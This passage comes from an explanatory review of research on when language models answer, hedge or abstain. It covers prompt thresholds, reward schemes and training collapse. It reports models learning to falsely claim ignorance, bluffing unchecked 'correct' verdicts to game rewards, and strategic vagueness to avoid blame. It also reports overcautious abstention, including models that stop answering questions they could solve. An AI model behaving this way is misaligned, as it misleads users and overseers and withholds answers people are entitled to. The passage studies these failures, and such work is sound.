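Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer given the payoffs. The table shows average scores on GPQA, where 1 is a perfect score and never answering scores 0.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold | One prompt | Three calls |
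|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +1 | −4 | 80% | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 | −1 | 20% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| +8 | −1 | 11% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Separating the three steps greatly reduced losses when the penalty for errors was high, though the models would still have done better by never answering. It slightly lowered scores when the penalty was low, because the models declined some questions on which even a random guess had a positive expected score. Listing the steps in a single prompt did not consistently improve scores.

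Two samples of the models' reasoning show how the last step can go wrong. Both involved 95% confidence and a penalty of 8. In one, the model calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, and answered. In the other, it skipped the arithmetic and declined, reasoning that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although 95% is above the 89% threshold for answering.

### What one extra line does

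Moon tested four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) at three training stages each, for 12 versions in all. The models answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The first set of prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated percentage and gives that percentage as credit for abstaining. A second set added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention rates.

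| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. The line had a large effect even when the prompt stated no scoring rule.

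Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. A prompt that gave no threshold and only told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer produced a rate of 55%.

The flat second row could partly reflect a ceiling, since abstention was already at 93%, but the first row had plenty of room to rise. Moon also tried eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In four of them, abstention with the extra line stayed between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold increased it by at most 3.4 points.

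A model can score well without following the threshold. At the 75% threshold and without the extra line, the larger OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 above the always-abstain baseline on the penalty scale, while all 12 small versions scored below it. But OLMo 2 32B abstained on 36% to 40% of questions at every threshold, so its usual abstention rate happened to suit the 75% threshold.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found equally large effects from wording. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of PopQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Without that instruction, each answered at least 96%.

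They also gave GPT-5 mini a reward for abstaining and varied each payoff. The share of questions answered in this table is calculated from their published error rates.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | About 69% | 42% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | About 69% | 43% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | About 43% | 29% |

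Raising the penalty a hundredfold had almost no effect, although it moved the threshold from 70% to 99.4%. Raising the reward for abstaining had an effect, but the model still answered about 43% of questions when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues' wording makes the threshold itself a reward for abstaining, and Moon found that raising it changed little. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of the reward.

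Prompts can still make abstention more useful. Zong and colleagues tested a prompt that combined payoffs, a request for stated confidence, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, 52% of the answers Llama-3-8B gave were wrong, compared with 57% when the researchers instead used a cutoff on stated confidence to select the same number of answers. For GPT-5 mini, the cutoff did better, with 32% wrong compared with 36% for the prompt.

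### Checking individual questions

Inconsistent decisions can cancel out in an average, because a model may start answering some questions while it stops answering others. Moon therefore checked each question separately. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold, its confidence must be below 50%, so it should also decline at 75% and 90%. A model that declines at 50% and answers at 90% can't be comparing those thresholds with one fixed probability.

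Moon put each question to the models at five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line, and counted the questions where a decision reversed in this way. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 versions and averaged 13.5%. With the extra line and three thresholds, it was at most 7.6%. This is weak evidence of compliance, since a model that declines every question would have no reversals.

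Most of the reversals came from OLMo 3, whose three versions had rates of 30% to 40%, while no other version exceeded 9%. The figures also depend on what counts as an abstention. The main grader, another language model, counted replies that gave no answer as abstentions, even if they contained no explicit statement of abstaining. Under a stricter rule that required an abstention phrase in the first sentence, OLMo 3's rates were 32% to 54% and the others' were at most 2.3%.

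A reversal doesn't prove that the model ignored the threshold. A different threshold might change how confident the model is, and some decisions are so close that any change to the prompt could reverse them. Moon sampled five replies to the same prompt for each of 100 questions from the final OLMo 3 model, and the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them.

### Giving the model the probability

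The models may have understood the rule but not known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, for example, the model should submit at a 50% threshold and abstain at a 90% threshold.

For a model that follows the rule exactly, the chance of submitting such an answer falls by 100 percentage points between those two thresholds. For the 12 versions, it fell by an average of 3.7 points, after subtracting any change in cases where the right decision was the same at both thresholds. This measure is strict, because a model that switches around the correct thresholds scores only 22 if the switch is gradual and 5 if it is even more gradual. But the models' own thresholds were also wrong. The final OLMo 3 model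 was equally likely to submit or abstain at a stated probability of 55% under the 50% rule and 68% under the 90% rule. For Tulu 3, the equivalent probability fell as the threshold in the rule rose.

Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 relied about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so its result is more informative. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average response rose from 3.7 to 18.2 points. Wu and colleagues' models similarly did better on a bare gamble.

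Two larger models responded much more strongly to the supplied probability, Qwen3-14B by 46 points and Phi-4 by 31, though on only 20 questions each. When they had to judge their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. The models could compare two numbers in a prompt, but they did not compare their own confidence with the threshold in the same way.

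### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer could instead let software apply the threshold. Moon collected answers from models told never to abstain, and took each model's P(True) for each answer, which is its own estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Moon adjusted these estimates to match the share of right answers on labelled questions, and the software released an answer only if its adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. The scores in this table are coverage × (accuracy − t), where t is the threshold, so never answering scores 0.

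| Threshold | Coverage: extra line | Coverage: software | Accuracy: extra line | Accuracy: software | Score: extra line | Score: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

This method can never answer more questions as the threshold rises. It was clearly better at 50%, where the extra line had made the models decline far too often. At 75% the difference was within the margin of error, and at 90% both scores were close to zero. Even at 50%, an ideal method that released every right answer and no wrong ones would have scored 0.237.

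The gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions, because the software was not clearly better at choosing them. When Moon had it pick as many questions as the models answered with the extra line, its picks were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate, again within the margin of error. Compared with decisions without the line, P(True) lost about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions, but that figure varied widely between models and depended on how Moon matched and graded the answers. It is therefore unclear how much usable knowledge the models failed to use.

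The labelled questions also have to resemble the new ones. When the software used scores adjusted on TriviaQA to answer PopQA questions at a 75% threshold, it answered 29% of them and did worse than never answering. With scores adjusted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, though it still beat the extra line at the 50% threshold. At the 75% threshold, it also did worse than never answering when the scores weren't adjusted.

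### Why the frontier models seem to respond

These results seem to conflict with Kalai and colleagues' experiment, in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The effect was sizable. GPT-5 got about half the questions right when told never to abstain, so at a penalty of 9 it would have scored about 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 by answering everything, but it scored −1.34.

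But such a score does not show that a model followed the threshold. On 200 similar questions at the same penalty, the final OLMo 3 model scored −1.17, slightly better than GPT-5, because it abstained on 86% of them. At a penalty of 3, it abstained on 88%, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

Moon also describes a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but did not apply it accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a 10% threshold, when even a fairly weak guess would have been worth making. The study found that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, was a cause of it. Large models may therefore abstain more when they are less confident without applying the cutoff they were given.

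Differences in whether prompts offer abstention can't explain the conflicting results. Mohamadi et al. and Wang et al. both offered it and mostly saw little change. Moon's extra line affected how often models abstained but did not make them follow the threshold.

The wording of the rule may explain more. Kalai et al. and Kumaran et al. gave the threshold as a probability, while the penalty sweeps gave the penalty in points, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 9 means a 90% threshold. But Moon's models had the easier wording and still did not respond, so models must need some further ability besides a clear threshold.

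That ability may depend on model size. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when given the probability. But the two models with 32 billion parameters changed their own decisions by less than one percentage point with the extra line, so any benefit from size must appear above that level or depend on how developers train their strongest models. The ten models in RiskEval included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, smaller models from the same families as two of the frontier models that did respond. They also saw different questions and a rule stated in points, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Running both wordings on the same frontier models and the same questions would help show which one did.

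None of these studies tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the newest models may follow a stated threshold much better. Even for the four frontier models, the published evidence shows only that they abstain more often overall. Nobody has reported whether their decisions on individual questions reverse, or whether they apply a threshold correctly when given the probability. The tests also used questions with short or multiple-choice answers, so they provide little evidence about long replies in which some claims are safer than others.

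If an airline wants its assistant to answer only at 97% confidence instead of 70%, changing the number in its instructions may not be enough. The airline could test this by running a few hundred past questions with each number, counting how many replies change, and checking whether the assistant answers any questions at 97% that it declined at 70%.

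## Training a model to answer, hedge or abstain

Stating a penalty in the prompt gives a developer only loose control over when a model abstains, so making the model reliably cautious may require training. But ordinary training often discourages caution because it rewards answers that sound certain.

### How training comes to favour confident answers

After pretraining, developers often show people, or another model, two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the assistant to score well with it. A rater who can't check a fact has to judge by how the reply reads. Suppose raters who can't see the fare record compare "Yes, your ticket is refundable" with "Probably, but check your booking", and choose the plain "yes" 60% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the two replies' rewards differ by the logarithm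 of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The plain "yes" gets this extra reward on Basic tickets as well as Flex ones, so the assistant learns to sound certain about both.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that training on human preferences makes replies sound confident at the expense of accuracy. Moon measured a related effect in four families of open models, before and after training on preferred replies. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy and the ranking of answers hardly changed. One adjustment to the spread of the probabilities removed nearly all the extra miscalibration. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, so raters' preference for confident replies is only one possible explanation.

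Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers doesn't depend on people's preferences, but it can bias a model toward guessing. The model answers, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, guessing is the best policy, as it is on a benchmark scored the same way, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining.

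Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for this training. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO reinforces the replies that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Suppose a model gives eight replies, of which three are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| Reward for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Group average | Right, relative to average | Wrong | "I don't know" |
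|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| +1, −1, 0 | −0.125 | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |

GRPO discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer under the right-or-wrong reward, but slightly encourages it under the three-valued reward because the model got fewer than half of its attempts right.

### From "I don't know" labels to three-valued rewards

Before developers used such rewards, they mostly taught abstention by example. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, finds questions the model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rewards in the table above with a version of R-Tuning in which a question counts as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions,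 which it answered without access to documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 53% | 15% | −21 |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | −14 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | −27 |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31% | 21% | 49% | +11 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, adding about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 questions. The three-valued reward removed 33 wrong answers and lost only one right one. R-Tuning removed fewer wrong answers and lost more right ones. It trains the model to imitate labels but doesn't score the model's own decisions about when to answer, so the model can learn to say "I don't know" too often. With another model, Qwen2.5 7B, R-Tuning and TruthRL produced similar error rates (11% and 13%), but the R-Tuned model gave only about half as many right answers.

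TruthRL's extra abstentions were fairly well placed. During training, abstention rose on questions where the model's other attempts were all wrong and fell on questions where at least one was right. But on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the trained Llama still gave about two wrong answers for each right one, so it would have scored better by never answering.

With a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the wrong-answer penalty L is 1 and the answer threshold is 50%. To train for the refund customer's 70% threshold, L would have to be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

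### Changing the reward for abstaining

Pan and colleagues object that a fixed reward treats easy and hard questions alike. Their method, TIAR, estimates difficulty from the group itself. If p̂ is the share of attempts that were right, it adjusts the score for abstaining by

1 − 2p̂

The adjustment is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded. This strengthens the training signal but doesn't change the threshold. An attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, and the adjustment, 1 − 2p̂, exceeds that only when p̂ is below 0.5. TIAR therefore wouldn't help an airline that wants more than 50% confidence.

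The adjustment also has to come at the right stage. When Pan and colleagues put it directly into the reward, it raised the group average on hard questions, which weakened the reinforcement of rare right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. TIAR instead adds it after GRPO has compared the replies. The gains were small. With Llama, TIAR beat the plain three-valued reward on abstention quality in 17 of 31 test sets, with almost identical accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, and an adjustment at 30% strength did worse than either none or the full amount, which is hard to explain except as noise or instability.

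A developer can move the threshold by changing the payoffs. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions.

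| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At a 25% threshold, a blind guess among four options breaks even, and neither model abstained. As the reward for abstaining rose, Qwen gradually became more cautious, while Granite changed abruptly and eventually stopped answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the contrast between the models is too large to be noise.

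On open-ended maths questions, Granite had the opposite problem. It said "I don't know" to 0.03% of them before training and to none after training with a reward of −0.25. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model produces, and Granite almost never produced this one. Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model briefly first, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%. Replacing the answers that the model had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, worked less well. After that fine-tuning, about 60% of the model's replies were "I don't know", and reinforcement learning did not correct this.

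### One model for each penalty

In a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues instead vary the wrong-answer penalty L and train a separate model for each value. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The last three columns are scores per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
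|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | About 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | About 6% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each of these models scored best at the penalty it was trained for. Among all five models, however, the one trained for a given penalty came first at only three of the five penalties.

A company whose products need different thresholds would prefer one adjustable model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained throughout on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the adjustable one, which seems to have learned a compromise between the penalties.

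Separate models can also work in sequence, with the most cautious one answering first and each passing the problems it abstains on to a bolder one. On MATH, a sequence of five models got 90% of problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, while a majority vote among 16 answers got 91%. But the boldest model almost never abstains, so the error rate rose to 10%. Without that model, the sequence got 89% right and 7% wrong, about the same as the L = 1 model alone.

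### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also began by varying a stated threshold during training. Changing the threshold barely affected the model's abstentions, and the model declined too often even at a threshold of zero. They then had the model always answer and state its confidence, and used a separate rule to decide whether to show the answer.

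They derived the reward for this from the same payoffs. For any threshold t, let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering breaks even at confidence t. If the model states confidence c, the rule releases the answer at every threshold below c and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

- 2c − c² if the answer is right
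- −c² if it is wrong

One possible training reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. The model does best under this reward by stating its real confidence. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, a model that correctly states a probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it also gains by finding better answers.

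RLCR, an earlier method, likewise adds a Brier score to a reward for correctness. Another method, Rewarding Doubt, trains stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best in expectation when the stated probability is honest. Wu and colleagues note that it requires a developer to balance accuracy against calibration by hand. In their derivation, the choice of thresholds to average over sets the balance, so a developer could give more weight to the thresholds that matter most.

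The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They included GPT-5, which they had not trained, for comparison.

| | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 29% | 0.72 | 63 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.79 | 56 points |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 18 points |
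| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 16 points |

After training, the small model was better than GPT-5 at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct, despite having much less knowledge, and its accuracy did not fall. The benefit only partly carried over to other subjects. On SimpleQA's factual questions, where the model got 6% right, training cut its calibration error from 82 points to 46, similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45. But a model that always stated 6% confidence would have had almost no calibration error.

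The same reward can train a model to hedge more precisely. Wu and colleagues had the model divide its solution into steps and state its confidence in each, although the grader checked only the final answer. One version multiplied these confidences to get the confidence in the whole solution. That allows overconfidence in each step, because ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which may be about right for a bad solution even if most of its steps are wrong. Another version used the lowest confidence of any step, which encourages the model to report low confidence in the weakest step. This version distinguished right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training. An assistant trained this way could mark the doubtful part of an answer instead of hedging all of it.

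Mohamadi and colleagues compared their single-penalty models with one trained in the style of RLCR, applying the threshold to that model's stated confidence. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the single-penalty models scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. At a strict threshold, a small error in stated confidence, such as 95% instead of 90%, matters a great deal, and a model trained for one penalty doesn't have to state its confidence as a number. That favours Reinforced Hesitation where the penalty is known and fixed, as long as the training doesn't fail outright.

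### A race between accuracy and abstention

Whether this training fails seems to depend on how the model's accuracy compares with the threshold during training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K's maths problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so answering every problem would give an average reward of 0.701 − 0.299L, which reaches zero when L is about 2.34. Above that penalty, a model with fixed accuracy that had to treat all problems alike should always abstain.

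| Penalty | Accuracy needed to break even | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (a quarter of 2.34) | 37% | Abstained on 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 (0.8 times) | 65% | Abstained on 3% |
| 2.9 (1.25 times) | 75% | Still answered 94% |
| 9.4 (four times) | 90% | Abstained on at least 99% (two runs) |

With the penalty at 1.25 times the predicted switching point, the model kept answering because training also made it better at maths. Its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, while it was still answering most problems. Skipping hard problems can't explain much of this rise, because accuracy rose just as clearly at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. At four times the switching point, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, below the required 90%, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. Once a model stops answering,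 it gets no more practice, so its accuracy can't reach the required level.

Jha and colleagues' results fit the same comparison. Granite's original accuracy of 47% was above the 37.5% threshold, where it kept answering, but below the 50% and 65% thresholds, where it mostly or entirely stopped. Qwen's original accuracy of 67.5% was above all four thresholds. A race may also explain one of Mohamadi and colleagues' runs on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering and never recovered.

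Even at a penalty of 9.4, an ideal model would answer the problems it was sure of. But Bottman and Oblomkov's model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the milder penalty it was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had often failed and 1% of the rest. Only one run used that penalty, so it is uncertain exactly how low the penalty must be for the model to keep answering.

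### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

A grader can compare an answer with a key, but it can't easily check whether a model that replied "I don't know" really didn't know. If that reply earns a higher reward than attempting an answer, training can teach a model to claim ignorance falsely. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the same thing happens with any verdict that a grader rewards without checking.

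In their programming task, the model reads a short program and calls it correct or buggy. To call it buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and the grader tests that input. A valid one earns r. "Correct" always earns b, because the grader doesn't verify it. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff with a certain payoff of b, while a real attempt to find the bug earns r with probability p, the model's success rate. GRPO therefore reinforces the bluff when b > pr, and the honest attempt when

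pr/b > 1

Chow's rule applies here too, except that the safe option, answering "correct", is now a false claim. That answer earned a reward of 0.3, and a 3-billion-parameter code model found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. Looking for a bug therefore had the higher expected reward only if finding one earned more than 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41.

| Reward for a proven bug | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
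|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 66% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.82 | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.23 | 3 | 93% | 45% |

Just below break-even, the model learned to call every program correct. At pr/b = 1.25, honesty also fell to zero by step 30, but it had recovered to 39% when training ended at step 100. The drop comes from the correct programs in the training set. Training the model to call one of them correct also makes it more likely to call other programs correct, including buggy ones. For honesty to improve from the first step, pr/b must exceed 1 + κ, where κ measures the strength of this effect. The effect fades once the model is consistent on the correct programs.

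The spillover works in the other direction too, so raising the reward for catching bugs eventually causes new errors. At pr/b = 3, the push toward "buggy" outweighed the training on correct programs, and the model called more than half of them buggy. A second code model called 48% of correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated the limit for both models at about 2.2, using measurements taken before training. When they trained the first model on buggy programs alone, it stopped calling any program correct. Similarly, a refund assistant might start telling Flex customers that they can't have a refund if its developer rewarded "no" too heavily or trained it only on Basic tickets.

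A separate logic task shows why a real check helps. In four runs at pr/b = 0.95, slightly below break-even, the model shifted toward bluffing and then recovered as its honest attempts became more accurate. In four matching runs, the honest verdict earned the same amount on average, but at random regardless of whether the attempt was valid, and all four ended in bluffing. The models that bluffed had not lost the ability to tell true cases from false ones, since a probe fitted to the model's activations before training still separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

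### Why a model can get stuck in silence

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why constant abstention is hard to escape. They treat the choice to answer as a switch with a setting v, so that the model answers with probability σ(v), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Training changes v in proportion to

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

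This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that has almost stopped answering learns to answer again only very slowly.

Developers usually add a term called a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, and they might expect it to bring the answers back. But Che and colleagues show that its pull on the switch is

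σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting setting. The same factor shrinks both forces, so the penalty becomes ineffective when the developer needs it most.

This collapse can occur only if answering everything loses points on average and a single setting controls whether the model answers different questions. If each question had its own setting, the model could stop answering the hard ones without affecting the easy ones. The decline is easy to miss because the average reward rises toward zero as errors disappear, so a developer who watched only that number would think training was going well.

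Standard GRPO adds a further distortion by dividing each score by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know" and the other is a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6. With a penalty of 4.5 it is still −√7, because the larger penalty increases the spread by the same factor. When answers are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, so the effective threshold is 50%, even if a penalty of 4.5 was meant to set it at 82%. Leaving out the division avoids this distortion but doesn't prevent collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov left it out, and their model still stopped answering at the highest penalty.

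Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training updates, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model started answering again much later, as the theory predicts for some models. The proofs cover simplified models, and an ordinary language model doesn't meet all their assumptions, so developers can't use them to determine exactly which penalty is safe.

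Che and colleagues propose a remedy close to that of Wu and colleagues. During training, the model always answers and states its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and uses a proper scoring rule to score the stated confidence. Afterwards, software withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Because the model never abstains during training, it can't get stuck abstaining. In Che and colleagues' tests, this method raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

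### Abstention that one line can undo

A model trained to abstain may do so only when the prompt resembles those it saw in training. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions with a stated threshold of either 50% or 90%. The target was an answer if the model's adjusted P(True) was above the threshold, and an abstention otherwise. Moon then tested the model at these and other thresholds, and did the same with a version trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

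| Threshold in the prompt | Coverage, trained at two thresholds | Coverage, trained at four |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although it should answer more at a lower threshold. Training at four thresholds corrected this, and decisions on individual questions almost never reversed. But at 75%, neither version clearly did better than never answering.

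Moon then added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. At the 75% threshold, coverage rose from 1% to at least 93% with the first version, and to 93% with the second. The sentence has nothing to do with confidence, so the training had evidently made abstention depend on the exact form of the prompt. Companies that deploy models add many such instructions, usually without knowing how they affect abstention.

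Training OLMo to state its confidence went no better. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for nearly every answer, which improved average calibration but made the number useless for choosing between answers. Moon used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce target numbers, while Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning and a different model, so the two results don't conflict directly. In single runs with Qwen2.5 7B, both of Moon's methods beat the always-abstain baseline at 75%. The choice of model evidently matters, so success with one model is weak evidence about another.

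### Choosing a reward

If a developer serves companies with different thresholds, the evidence favours rewarding the model for correct answers and honestly reported confidence, and having software apply each company's threshold. One well-calibrated model could then serve both the refund customer, at 70%, and the airline, at 97%. The attempts to train one model to follow a changing threshold mostly failed. The grader must also reward useful detail, or the model could raise its confidence by giving vaguer answers.

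Training for a single penalty can work better when the threshold is known and the model is accurate enough. A 70% threshold requires a penalty of about 2.3. An assistant that is right about 80% of the time would still gain by answering everything at that penalty, so it can keep answering while it learns which questions to skip. A 97% threshold requires a penalty of about 32. The same assistant would lose heavily by answering everything at that penalty, and it would probably stop answering altogether before it learned to pick out its safest answers.

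Starting with a milder reward and tightening it later may reduce that risk. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on their logic task by first training the model with a high reward for honest attempts, then cutting that reward. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78–82%. Models trained on the lower reward from the start ended at 20–47%. For abstention, the equivalent would be raising the penalty only after the model's accuracy has passed the next threshold, L/(1 + L). Nobody has shown that this works for "I don't know", and it can't help if the assistant has no way to get the missing information. For example, without the fare record, practice won't make the assistant more than 80% sure of the ticket type.

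Developers should track right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately during training, since the average reward can rise even as the model stops giving useful answers. They also need a training set in which each type of reply is right for some questions, and a model that already says "I don't know" often enough for reinforcement learning to work with. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may be less fragile. Developers can easily repeat Moon's test on any of these models by adding a few ordinary instructions to the prompt, such as a request for brevity, and checking whether the model still abstains on the same questions.

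## Auditing for strategic noncommittal answers

Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable and the travel assistant replies, "Refunds depend on several conditions." The assistant may be unsure which ticket the customer has. Or it may be 95% confident but have learned in training that only a definite answer can lose points. Strategic noncommittal answering means staying vague or silent, despite being confident enough to answer, because committing could bring a penalty. Training can produce this habit without a conscious plan.

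### Four causes of a vague reply

| Cause | Why the travel assistant is vague | Accuracy if it has to answer | What should change the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real doubt | It can't tell which fare the customer has | Near chance | More information |
| Poor use of knowledge | It could work out the fare, but something in the prompt sets off a vague reply | Above chance | Different wording |
| A policy of neutrality | Its developer or the airline told it not to take a position on this subject | Often above chance | A different subject or different instructions |
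| Avoidance of blame | A definite error could count against it or the airline | Above chance | Moving the penalty to someone else |

Under Chow's rule, a model should abstain more often when a wrong answer would do the user more harm, so a model that becomes vaguer as the user's stakes rise isn't necessarily avoiding blame. To detect blame avoidance, an auditor has to keep the user's stakes fixed and change only what happens to the assistant or its operator. Vagueness can also have overlapping causes. If an airline orders its assistant to stay neutral about refunds because the airline fears complaints, the assistant is following a policy and the airline is avoiding blame.

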